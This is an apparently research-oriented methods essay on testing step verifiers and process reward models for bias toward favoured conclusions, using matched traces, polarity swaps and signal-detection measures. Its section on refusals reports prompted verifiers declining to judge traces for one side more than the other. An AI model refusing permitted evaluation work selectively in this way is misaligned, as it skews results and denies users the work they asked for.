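The tester has to swap the whole argument to find out how a verifier treats the same reasoning when it supports the opposite conclusion. This requires matched traces, which have the same inferential structure and the same flaws but argue for opposite conclusions.

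### How early a trace shows its direction

Language models often settle on an answer long before they finish writing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the shift from passing guesses to a stable answer often happens in a single step. Across the five models in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer.

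These results show when the model writing the trace can give its answer, which may be before a reader can tell what the answer will be. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash longer and longer portions of a trace and having it name the answer the trace had committed to, or "N/A" if the text didn't settle it. On MMLU-Redux, where questions mostly need recall, the models writing the traces could give their final answers well before Gemini could identify them from the text. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, there was almost no such gap.

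So a tester should check when the direction becomes visible in the traces being used. The tester can cut each trace after every step and have a separate model predict its conclusion, with "cannot tell" as an option. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar prompt, in which a verifier predicts the answer from the question and the reasoning. If the separate model can identify the conclusion before the flawed step, swapping only the answer leaves the original direction visible at the step that matters most for the test.

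### One argument in four cells

Here are four versions of an invented argument about a town called Ashby. The first two lines are premises, which the verifier should take as given.

| | Unemployment fell | Unemployment rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 1. Every town that adopted the policy saw unemployment fall.<br>2. Ashby adopted the policy.<br>3. So unemployment fell in Ashby.<br>4. So Ashby adopted the policy and unemployment fell there.<br>**No step should fail** | 1. Every town that adopted the policy saw unemployment rise.<br>2. Ashby adopted the policy.<br>3. So unemployment rose in Ashby.<br>4. So Ashby adopted the policy and unemployment rose there.<br>**No step should fail** |
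| Invalid | 1. Every town that adopted the policy saw unemployment fall.<br>2. Unemployment fell in Ashby.<br>3. So Ashby adopted the policy.<br>4. So Ashby adopted the policy and unemployment fell there.<br>**Step 3 should fail** | 1. Every town that adopted the policy saw unemployment rise.<br>2. Unemployment rose in Ashby.<br>3. So Ashby adopted the policy.<br>4. So Ashby adopted the policy and unemployment rose there.<br>**Step 3 should fail** |

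Step 3 fails in the bottom row because unemployment can fall or rise in a town for other reasons. The premises allow for a town that never adopted the policy and saw the same change.

The test needs step 4 because without it, both invalid traces would end with "So Ashby adopted the policy" and wouldn't argue for opposite conclusions. With it, the two traces in each column share a conclusion, and the conclusions of the two columns can't both be true. Step 4 only joins steps 2 and 3, so it is valid in every cell. Some verifiers follow the convention of Jia and colleagues, which counts everything after the first error as wrong, and these should reject step 4 in the bottom row too, so it is safer to compare the marks on step 3.

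The tester also has to tell the verifier that a step "follows" only if it must be true whenever the earlier steps are true. Otherwise the two invalid traces may not be equally bad. Suppose a fifth of all towns adopted the policy, and that among the rest, unemployment fell in 80% and rose in 20%. If every adopter saw a fall, the chance that a town with falling unemployment is an adopter is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 24%

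If every adopter saw a rise, the chance that a town with rising unemployment is an adopter is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 56%

A verifier that scored step 3 by how likely it was to be true could reasonably score the "rose" version higher without being biased.

The valid row is needed because a verifier that rejects every step would mark both invalid traces correctly and treat both directions alike. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) generalize this point to language models used as judges. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect what it is judging, and change it when the edit does. They prove that a judge can do arbitrarily well on either requirement while failing the other.

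Their measurements suggest that this is a problem in practice. They made small edits to scientific claims and set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim go beyond its evidence. A step verifier this insensitive would show little difference between the "fell" and "rose" versions only because it detects few flaws in either.

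A search found no published studies that give PRMs matched traces for opposite conclusions. The training pairs of Agrawal and colleagues differ in step quality, not in the direction of the argument.

### Reversing the polarity

The Ashby traces keep the logical form and reverse one word, which gives the tightest match. "Fell" and "rose" have the same number of letters, and the valid and invalid versions contain the same sentences with two rearranged.

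A proof checker can confirm that the structure is the same. Write A for "adopted the policy" and F for "saw unemployment fall". The valid trace goes from ∀x (A(x) → F(x)) and A(Ashby) to F(Ashby), and this inference has a short proof. The invalid trace goes from ∀x (A(x) → F(x)) and F(Ashby) to A(Ashby), and a program can find a counterexample to it. Replacing F with R, for "saw unemployment rise", changes neither result.

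However, the proof checker works only on the formulas, so someone still has to confirm that the sentences mean the same thing. *VeriLogic* (2026), a method that trains models with rewards for checkable proofs, has a similar limit. Its checks cover the submitted proofs and the stated verdicts but do not independently verify every step the model writes in ordinary language.

Reversing the polarity doesn't make the premises equally plausible. The verifier may treat it as plausible that unemployment fell in every adopting town but implausible that it rose in every one. The choice of opposite also matters, because "did not fall" is longer than "fell", adds a negation, and covers towns where unemployment stayed the same.

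A related method keeps the claim and changes its subject. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 2,947 minimal pairs that differ only in the word for the subject. However, the same claim can be reasonable about one subject and absurd about another.

### Exchanging labels on the same data

An argument from data can keep all of its numbers while the tester exchanges the column headings, as Kahan and colleagues did in a 2013 experiment on how people interpret statistics. Here is an invented table of towns:

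| | Unemployment fell | Unemployment rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted the policy | 75 | 25 |
| Did not adopt it | 40 | 10 |

A flawed trace could include the argument that falls in unemployment were more common among adopting towns because 75 of them had one, compared with only 40 other towns. The error is comparing counts instead of rates. Unemployment fell in 75% of adopting towns and 80% of the others, so falls were actually less common among adopters.

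With the headings swapped, the same flawed step leads to the conclusion that rises were more common among adopters, while the valid comparison shows that they were less common. The two tables therefore provide all four combinations of valid or flawed reasoning with a conclusion for or against the policy, using identical arithmetic throughout.

The data in one table may still be less plausible to a verifier than the data in the other. "Fell" also moves from the left column to the right, so the tester should reverse the column order in half of the tables.

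### Planting the same error in both traces

For longer arguments, a tester can write a sound trace for each side and put the same error in both. The tester could instead collect flawed traces that models produce on their own, but in mathematics, those with right answers can be hard to find. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found them extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 traces with right answers had low scores for their reasoning. GPT-4 faulted a much larger share in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification*, so the rate depends on the task and on the standard for judging the reasoning. Flawed traces should often reach the right answer when a question has only two possible conclusions, but the errors models make on one side would rarely match those on the other.

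Language models can write the flawed traces. The prompt that Mancoridis and Hitzig used to get bad rationales for right answers tells the model not to hint that the explanation is wrong and to begin with the answer. A tester would need to change the second instruction, because otherwise the verifier would see the answer before the flaw.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) has useful rules for such edits, although its purpose is to test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning. An edit may make a step false, but it must change only that step and must not mention or hint at the answer that should result. If it is unclear which answer the edited trace supports, the example is discarded.

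The same error can still be more serious in one trace than in the other. Suppose both traces ignore a national boom in the year Ashby adopted the policy. In the trace that credits the policy with a fall in unemployment, the omission is serious because the boom could explain the fall. In the trace that blames the policy for a rise, leaving out the boom does not weaken the argument, because a boom makes the rise harder to attribute to anything else. The traces would be better matched if the first ignored a boom and the second ignored a recession.

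In mathematics, the opposite conclusion usually needs its own question, because valid steps from true premises can't reach a false answer. "Is 3/7 greater than 2/5?" and "Is 2/5 greater than 3/7?" have opposite answers, and the working for both compares 15/35 with 14/35. Both traces can also contain the same flaw, since comparing only the numerators gives the right answer each time. This pair can test whether the verifier treats "yes" and "no" differently, but not whether it overlooks flaws when the answer is correct, because both answers are correct.

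### Asking a model to argue each side

The quickest method is to have a language model write an argument for each conclusion, which produces realistic text on almost any question. Zahraei and colleagues assembled 27,756 persuasive arguments with controlled stances, on subjects including matters of opinion and misinformation.

Using the same topic and instructions for both sides does not ensure that the traces match in other ways. The writing model may produce more arguments for one side, or argue more carefully for the conclusion it would give by default. The two traces will probably contain different errors in different places, so a difference in the verifier's marks could reflect a real difference in quality.

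Unequal quality does less harm when it works against the expected effect. Zahraei and colleagues found that judges gave a bare assertion 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness if it agreed with the model's training, and gave a well-crafted opposing argument 1 or 2. Better writing can't explain that result. But the judges rated persuasiveness, not validity, and a bare assertion has no steps to check.

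For a step verifier, having a model write the trace for one conclusion and then reversing its polarity to produce the trace for the opposite conclusion is a better approach, even if the result reads less naturally.

### Checking the premises

A verifier may give lower scores to steps that rest on a premise it rates as doubtful. The simplest precaution is to instruct it to accept the premises. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese benchmark of arguments that conflict with common beliefs, uses a prompt that instructs the model to focus strictly on the logical relationship between premises and conclusion. The prompt also includes a warning that the argument may conflict with beliefs. A tester should leave out this warning because it reveals the purpose of the test.

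Such instructions don't always work. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) found that models consistently reasoned worse from premises that contradicted their knowledge than from premises that agreed with it. The paper suggests that the models have the necessary logical ability but fail to set their knowledge aside.

The tester can therefore measure how plausible the premises are and discard badly matched pairs. The judge prompt in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) separates whether an argument's premises are worthy of belief from whether they are relevant and give enough support, but it covers all of this in one pass with the conclusion visible. For matched traces, the verifier should rate each premise by itself in a new session, so that the conclusion can't influence the rating.

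Another check is to replace the subject matter with invented terms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) turns "All calculators are machines" into "All blargs are zimons". The Ashby premise could become "Every norb that adopted the tavik saw its plim fall", with a twin in which the plim rises. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), human raters placed nonsense statements between the believable and unbelievable ones, where a neutral version should fall.

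If the verifier still treats "fall" and "rise" differently in the neutral version, the topic of unemployment can't be the reason. If the difference disappears, the subject matter caused it, and the reason could be the plausibility of the premises, the appeal of the conclusion, or the familiarity of the argument.

Familiarity is particularly hard to isolate. For some debates, a model's training data probably contains one side's standard arguments far more often than the other's, and the model may accept a flawed step because it appeared often in training. Using invented towns doesn't prevent this, since the argument itself can be familiar. A language model with public weights can provide a rough check by measuring how predictable each trace's wording is, so that the two sides can be compared.

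### Checking length and wording

Length can have a large effect on step scores. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini underestimated the share of correct steps by 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters and by 30 points for longer ones. Part of this gap comes from position, because long steps tend to appear later in a trace. The largest error, 44 points, was for steps near the end that restated earlier material. Matched traces therefore need flawed steps of similar length in the same position.

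Padding the shorter trace is a risky way to match lengths. Chen and colleagues had a model lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, and it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make claims of their own. For 67.4% of the first 46 padded items, most annotators thought the meaning had changed. Three rewrites of the prompt failed to fix the problem, but a program that rejected text containing any of a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

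Comparing average lengths can also miss a difference. Chen and colleagues used two broad kinds of edit that changed sentence length by similar amounts (medians of 5.0% and 5.3%), but one mostly lengthened sentences and the other mostly shortened them.

A more general check is to measure how well a simple program does without understanding the argument. Chen and colleagues trained predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, and tested them on public benchmarks for judges. The predictors picked the preferred response from a pair 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In RewardBench, whose designers had tried to control for length, choosing the shorter response was right 59.7% of the time. A tester can train similar predictors to separate valid traces from invalid ones, on examples with different subject matter. If they succeed,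 the verifier could also be succeeding through surface features.

Matching fluency matters too, because Agrawal and colleagues link high PRM scores to fluent, locally plausible steps. Human raters can compare the fluency of the two traces and check that their flaws are equally serious. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators didn't know which sentence in a pair had been edited or what any model had output about it. Three people labelled all 478 pairs, and the team discarded any type of edit with average agreement below 75%.

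But human raters can have the same bias as the verifier. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) warns that crowd workers are likely to rely on their beliefs because they earn more by working quickly. For polarity swaps, the tester can blank out "fell" and "rose" before people rate the argument. If a model wrote a separate trace for each side, blanking out a word isn't enough, and it helps to recruit raters who disagree about the question.

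### Handling refusals

A prompted verifier may decline to judge the trace for one of the two conclusions. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political reasoning. Only three models gave enough responses in all four studies, and the other seven often declined more in some conditions than in others.

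If a verifier refuses many of the "rose" traces, the ones it does judge may be the milder ones. The tester should report refusals separately for each cell and compare only pairs where the verifier judged both traces, though those pairs may still be unrepresentative. Suppose a verifier judges 80 of 100 flawed "rose" traces and accepts 60 of them. Its acceptance rate is 75% ignoring refusals, but could have been anywhere from 60% to 80% if it had judged all 100. If its rate on the "fell" traces is 70%, the tester can't tell which rate would be higher without the refusals.

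Close matching can reduce refusals. Zahraei and colleagues report that their minimal pairs bypass refusals that models learned in training. Refusals don't affect PRMs, which return a score for any text.

### Measuring which conclusion the verifier favours

Matched traces can show that a verifier treats two directions differently, but they can't show that it does so because it favours one of the conclusions. The tester has to measure that separately, and the right measurement depends on what "favoured" means:

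- For a conclusion the verifier knows to be correct, the tester has it solve the problem several times without seeing a trace.
- For a conclusion it finds believable, the tester has it rate how likely the bare statement is to be true.
- For a conclusion it prefers, the tester asks for its view on the policy, with several wordings and with the options in both orders.

The last two can differ. A verifier could support a policy and still doubt that unemployment fell in every town that adopted it.

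These measurements belong in a separate session, because an opinion given after reading an argument may be a result of that argument. Pate and colleagues compared models' support for a policy with how much stronger the models rated the arguments for it than those against it. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the two were strongly correlated, at 0.67 and 0.66 in the two studies that measured both. But the model had read the arguments before giving its opinion, so strong arguments could have changed its view, its view could have affected its ratings, or both.

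As a similar precaution, human participants in the 2022 study of content effects rated how believable the statements were only after finishing the reasoning tasks, and they rated versions they hadn't seen. With a language model, a new session removes any memory of the earlier task. Each trace should also go in its own session, so that the verifier can't detect the pairing and make its answers consistent. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in simulated court judgments, likewise uses a separate query for each altered version of the facts.

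The tester should measure how much each verifier favours a conclusion, since one model can favour a conclusion that another does not. Labels from a dataset's designers reflect what people generally find believable, which may not match what a particular model favours.

The test must also separate the effect of favour from the effect of wording. Suppose a verifier favours the policy and accepts the flawed step in 40% of "unemployment fell" traces but only 25% of "unemployment rose" traces. The difference might come from the conclusion it favours or from the word "fell". Rewriting the traces about *employment* separates these explanations, because good news for the policy now uses the word "rose". The verifier should then accept the flawed step more often in "employment rose" traces if favour is the cause, and in "employment fell" traces if the word is the cause.

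Comparing verifiers with opposite views is another way to separate the effect of favouring a conclusion from the effect of wording. The effect of favouring a conclusion should reverse between the two verifiers, while a wording effect that they share should not.

PRMs are harder to test for this because they can't state an opinion. A tester could give a PRM the bare conclusions as one-step traces and compare the scores, but wording may affect those scores just as it may in the main test. The language model that developers trained to make the PRM can answer questions, but the training may have changed which conclusions it favours. Without a better measure, a score gap between matched traces shows only that the PRM's scores depend on the direction of the argument.

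## Measuring a difference between the two directions

Once a verifier has scored a set of matched traces, the tester has to turn the scores into a measure of bias. The most direct one is the paired score difference. Suppose the tester already knows which conclusion the verifier prefers (the arithmetic is the same for one it finds believable or knows to be correct). For pair i,

D_i = score of the flawed step in the favoured trace − score of the matching step in the disfavoured trace

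If a PRM scores the flawed step 0.62 when the argument supports the favoured policy and 0.47 when it opposes that policy, D_i is 0.15. The mean of D_i over all pairs is how much higher the PRM scores a flawed step, on average, when the argument supports the favoured policy than when it opposes it.

The mean difference is only useful if the tester subtracts the scores in the right direction for every pair. Suppose a tester has pairs on 40 policies and always subtracts the "policy failed" score from the "policy worked" score. If the verifier scores "policy worked" 0.3 higher for 20 policies and 0.3 lower for the other 20, the mean difference is zero even though every pair shows a large effect. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this cancellation, but random noise alone makes that average positive. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 produces an average absolute difference of about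 0.16.

A better solution is to relate the differences to the verifier's measured preferences. The tester keeps the subtraction in a fixed direction ("worked" minus "failed") and fits a line:

D_i = a + b × f_i + error

Here f_i is how much the verifier favours the "worked" conclusion, from −1 to +1, measured in a separate session. The intercept a is the difference that remains when the verifier has no preference, which could come from the wording. In the example with 40 policies, a is 0 and the slope b is 0.3.

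An effect that is the same in every pair doesn't change the slope. A verifier that marks down all "failed" arguments by 0.2, regardless of the policy, has a slope of zero and an intercept of 0.2. Errors in measuring favour bring the estimated slope closer to zero. If only 60% of the variation in f_i is real, a true slope of 0.3 will be estimated as about 0.18. The slope also can't establish causation, because the policies a verifier favours may be those with the more plausible premises.

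For verifiers that only accept or reject, the tester can use the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ. With PRM scores, the flip rate depends heavily on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, a pair scoring 0.52 and 0.48 counts as a flip, but a pair scoring 0.95 and 0.55 does not.

The flip rate also ignores direction. Suppose that in 100 flawed pairs, a verifier accepts only the favoured version in 25 and only the disfavoured version in 10. The flip rate is 35%, but the acceptance rates differ by just 15 percentage points. The tester should report both counts, which McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, can compare. (In the VAIR study, the choice of items meant that flips could only go one way, so this comparison was not possible.)

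### Discrimination and threshold

A tester can compute all of these measures from flawed steps alone, but the result is then ambiguous. A verifier that accepts more flawed steps for favoured conclusions may be worse at recognising flaws in steps that support them, or it may accept all such steps more readily, valid or flawed. The tester needs the valid traces from the four-cell design to tell which is happening.

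Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. In its simplest form, each step has some apparent strength for the verifier, and valid steps look stronger on average than invalid ones. The verifier accepts a step if its strength exceeds a threshold. H is the share of valid steps that the verifier accepts, and F is the share of invalid steps that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Then

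d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Discrimination, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average strengths of valid and invalid steps. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. The verifier is lenient if c is negative and strict if c is positive.

Here is an invented case:

| | Favoured conclusion | Disfavoured conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
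| Valid steps accepted (H) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Invalid steps accepted (F) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Raw gap (H − F) | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| z(H) | 1.64 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | −1.04 |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.70 | 0.10 |

d' is almost the same in both columns, so the verifier tells valid from invalid steps about equally well in each. Its threshold is lower when it favours the conclusion, which raises H by 15 points and F by 25. H rises less because acceptance of valid steps is already near its ceiling. The raw gap therefore shrinks, which misleadingly suggests that the verifier is worse at telling the steps apart when it favours the conclusion.

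A change in threshold is still a bias. This verifier accepts 40% of flawed steps for conclusions it favours and 15% for those it doesn't, and it rejects sound steps four times as often for disfavoured conclusions. If only the threshold differs between the two directions, a developer could in principle restore equal treatment by using a separate cut-off for each, but no cut-off can restore a lost ability to tell sound steps from flawed ones.

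Raw accuracy has a similar problem. A tester might compare accuracy on items where validity and preference agree (valid and favoured, or invalid and disfavoured) with accuracy on items where they conflict. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, show algebraically that the two accuracies can be equal only if the verifier accepts the same share of steps in both directions. In the invented case, the accuracies are 90% and 70%, and the 20-point difference is the difference in acceptance rates in another form. It doesn't measure the ability to detect flaws, although it looks like a failure of reasoning under conflict.

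The formulas can fail on small samples because a verifier may accept every valid step, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of accepted steps and 1 to the total, so a verifier that accepts all 20 valid steps gets a rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976.

With PRM scores, the tester can vary the cut-off and plot H against F to produce a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen valid step scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Comparing the areas for the two directions tests discrimination without relying on one cut-off or assuming that the strengths follow a normal curve.

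### The dispute over belief bias in people

Psychologists have argued about this distinction for years in research on belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) traces the argument to a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard. Participants accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones when it was unbelievable. The raw gap between valid and invalid arguments was zero for believable conclusions and 38 points for unbelievable ones. Researchers concluded that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe, and most theories of belief bias try to explain why.

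Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this reading in 2010. They argued that comparing raw gaps makes sense only if a change in threshold moves H and F by equal amounts, which would make the ROC a straight line. They had people rate their confidence in each judgement and used the ratings to plot the ROCs. The plots were curved, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve. Dube and colleagues concluded that believability changes only the threshold, and that the apparent difference in reasoning ability came from using the wrong measure.

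Rotello and Heit give the acceptance rates from two of these experiments. One varied believability. The other used abstract arguments, and the experimenters told one group that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another that 15% were, when half were valid in both groups. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates with the formulas for d' and c.

| Condition | H | F | H − F | d' | c |
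| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believable | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Told 85% valid | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.62 |
| Told 15% valid | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

In the belief experiment, the two values of d' are fairly close but not equal. The claim that discrimination didn't change comes from a fuller model in which the strength of valid arguments can vary more than that of invalid ones. A single pair of rates isn't enough to fit that model.

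The results on the abstract problems are a reason for caution about d' itself. The instructions were meant to change only people's willingness to say "valid", yet d' is much higher in the strict group. The groups contained different people, which may account for some of this. But Trippas and colleagues note that when valid arguments vary more in strength than invalid ones, d' overstates discrimination under a strict threshold and understates it under a lenient one. A tester can run a similar control on a verifier by telling it that most steps, or few steps, are valid. If d' changes as much under those instructions as it does between favoured and disfavoured conclusions, the difference between the conclusions is not good evidence that discrimination changed.

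In a 2011 reply, Klauer and Kellen reanalysed the data and argued that the ROC is straight when people simply answer "valid" or "invalid", and that belief bias is more than a change of threshold. Dube and colleagues defended their account the same year.

Trippas and colleagues, including Kellen and Dube, later pooled 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allowed for differences between people, arguments and studies. They found no general effect of believability on discrimination, which supports the 2010 conclusion. The curves were also not systematically lopsided, so researchers can use d' with ordinary yes-or-no answers after all, as long as their model allows for the same differences. But the effect of believability varied between people. In earlier work by Trippas, believability left discrimination unchanged only among participants of lower cognitive ability. The average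 effect across many verifiers could likewise be near zero while some of them discriminate worse in one direction, so each verifier needs its own test.

Their warning about pooling also applies to verifiers. In one of their examples, two people have the same discrimination (d' = 1) but different thresholds. One accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the other accepts 84% and 50%. Averaging their rates gives 57% and 28%, for a d' of only 0.76. Pooling topics lowers d' in the same way if a verifier is strict on some topics and lenient on others. If its threshold varies more between topics when it favours the conclusion, pooling will create a difference in discrimination that doesn't exist within any topic.

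The shape of the curve may also depend on the kind of argument. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* reports that for "if … then" arguments, believability again affected the threshold and not accuracy, but the ROC was almost perfectly straight, so it is worth plotting the curve before relying on d'.

Even a clear change in c has two possible explanations. A reasoner might apply a lower threshold to arguments with believable conclusions, or all such arguments, valid or not, might seem stronger. If they all seem stronger by the same amount, H and F change exactly as they would with a lower threshold. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, compare the two explanations for people and favour the lower threshold. For a verifier, c describes the pattern of acceptance but doesn't show what happens inside the model.

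### Leniency and strictness in step verifiers

Work on language models has begun to use the same measures. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested whether an earlier task changes how a verifier judges the next one. The study did not vary the conclusion, but its design also suits tests that do.

They used 929 ProcessBench traces that human annotators had marked correct and 929 that contained an error. Before some judgements, they added an exchange to the model's context in which it had checked and then repaired a different solution. In a control condition, the added exchange was equally long but involved no checking. The text of the judging task was identical in every condition. Three models judged each trace eight times under each of five wordings of the instructions.

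The earlier check and repair made the models more lenient. Compared with the control, they wrongly flagged fewer correct traces in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Compared with having no earlier exchange, the threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the change remained significant in 13 of them after correction for multiple tests. No change in d' was significant after that correction.

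The figures for Ministral-3-14B under the main wording show how lopsided the change was. The share of correct traces it accepted rose from 30.9% to 37.4%, and the share of flawed traces it accepted rose from 3.1% to 4.3%. By the formulas for d' and c, its discrimination barely changed, from about 1.37 to 1.40, while its threshold fell by about 0.16. (It remained a very strict verifier, and when Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of its wrongly flagged traces by hand, they judged 82% of the flags to be simply mistaken. More leniency was an improvement here.)

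The study does not establish that discrimination stayed the same. Thirteen of the 15 estimates of the change in d' were positive, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that their test for d' was half as sensitive as the one for c. This is because both measures combine the same two z values, but c divides the result by two, which also halves its standard error.

The invented case has the same weakness. Suppose its rates came from 100 different steps in each of the four cells. The difference in c is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.48 to 1.11, so the threshold clearly moved. The difference in d' is only 0.02, but its interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.65, so the data would be consistent with discrimination being a third better or a third worse for favoured conclusions.

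Two other models did not respond even to explicit instructions to be lenient or strict, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded them from the main analysis. For one of them, the earlier check and repair had a small effect in the opposite direction, so the leniency result does not hold for every verifier. The result is still another reason to judge each matched trace in its own session, because a verifier's threshold can depend on what it did before.

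In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the threshold directly. Generative verifiers tend to write one paragraph about each step. The team suspected that a model's activations at the blank line before each paragraph already show whether it leans towards acceptance or rejection. They had a verifier check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions where it sometimes found the error and sometimes passed the whole solution. To get a "strictness" direction, they subtracted the average activations before a wrong acceptance from those before a correct rejection. They built a "leniency" direction from correct solutions in a similar way.

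Adding the strictness direction to Qwen3-8B's activations on MATH problems reduced the number of flawed solutions the model passed as fully correct by up to 33.3%. Adding the leniency direction reduced rejections of correct solutions by up to 56.5%. Applying either direction to every solution improved accuracy on one kind of solution but reduced it on the other, as one would expect from moving a threshold.

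Their results also show why a single summary score can mislead. With a basic prompt, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 96.4% of the correct GSM8K solutions and located 17.9% of the errors. With a prompt to be more critical, it accepted 76.7% and located 22.2%. The model had mostly become stricter, but F1 rose from 30.2 to 34.5 because, for a given average, F1 is higher when the two accuracies are closer together. These figures can't be used directly in the formula for d', because a verifier gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it names the wrong step.

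To avoid the trade-off, Zhou and colleagues built VerifySteer, which first predicts from the model's activations whether the whole solution is correct. It then makes the verifier stricter if the solution looks wrong and, in one version, more lenient if it looks right. This raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3. However, the prediction may rely partly on the final answer. If so, the verifier's threshold depends on the conclusion by design, and a conclusion-swap test should show a large effect.

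### Setting a noise floor

To interpret a difference between the two directions, the tester needs to know how large a difference can arise when the conclusion stays the same. Some of that difference comes from randomness in the verifier. If the verifier accepts a step with probability 0.5, two runs on identical text will disagree half the time. At 0.9, they will disagree 18% of the time, so a flip rate of 18% might be due entirely to randomness.

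The tester can measure a difference between the two directions by having the verifier judge every trace several times at a sampling temperature above zero. Averaging the verdicts gives an acceptance rate for each trace and reduces the noise. A temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next word, is a poor shortcut. Mazaheri and Mazaheri note that each trace then gets a single yes or no, which hides any shift too small to change the most likely verdict. They also found that results at temperature zero can still differ between runs, because outputs can vary with how the server groups requests.

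PRMs give almost the same score each time they run on the same trace, so a noise floor measured from repeated runs is near zero. That would be too low for comparing matched traces, which differ in wording as well as direction. The tester therefore also needs versions of a trace with edits that change neither the conclusion nor the validity of any step, such as renaming Ashby. The spread of score differences between pairs of these versions is a fairer noise floor for judging the difference between "fell" and "rose".

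Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, provide two measures for this purpose. They made three kinds of change to the form of 4,687 traces while keeping the answer and its correctness, and compared the scores before and after. Write S for the original score of a trace, S' for its score after the edit, and Y for whether the trace is correct (1 or 0). The measures are

score inflation = mean of (S' − S)

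loss of correlation = corr(S, Y) − corr(S', Y)

They correspond roughly to threshold and discrimination. If an edit adds 0.1 to every score, it inflates the scores but leaves the correlation unchanged. If it raises some scores and lowers others at random, the mean stays the same but the correlation falls. Shihab and colleagues prove that when such noise is unrelated to both correctness and the original score, the new correlation is

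corr(S', Y) = corr(S, Y) × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_noise²)

where σ stands for a standard deviation. With an original correlation of 0.40 and noise as large as the spread of the original scores, the correlation falls to 0.28.

The two measures gave different results in practice. For Math-Shepherd-7B, one kind of edit reduced the average score by 0.027 but cut the correlation with correctness from 0.381 to about 0.25. Another PRM's correlation did not fall under that edit, but only because it was already low, at 0.100. A prompted language model's correlation fell by between 0.006 and 0.014 across the three kinds of edit.

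Shihab and colleagues also count the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10%. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, this inflation rate ranged from 13.9% to 47.6%, depending on the edit. The rate is a poor measure for comparing two directions because it depends on where the scores start. A rise from 0.02 to 0.03 counts, but a score of 0.95 can't rise by 10%. If the verifier already scores favoured conclusions higher, those scores have less room to rise enough to be counted.

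The correctness label used by Shihab and colleagues also needs to change. They label a trace by its final answer, so a PRM whose scores depended only on the answer would correlate very well with that label. For matched traces, the tester should correlate each step's score with that step's *validity*, separately for each direction.

Even harmless edits can have an effect. As a control, Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler into the traces, and Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by 0.012 ± 0.005. They call this statistically insignificant, but if the range is a 95% interval like their others, it excludes zero. A noise floor should account for this small effect, because a difference of 0.012 between two directions would be no larger than the effect of filler.

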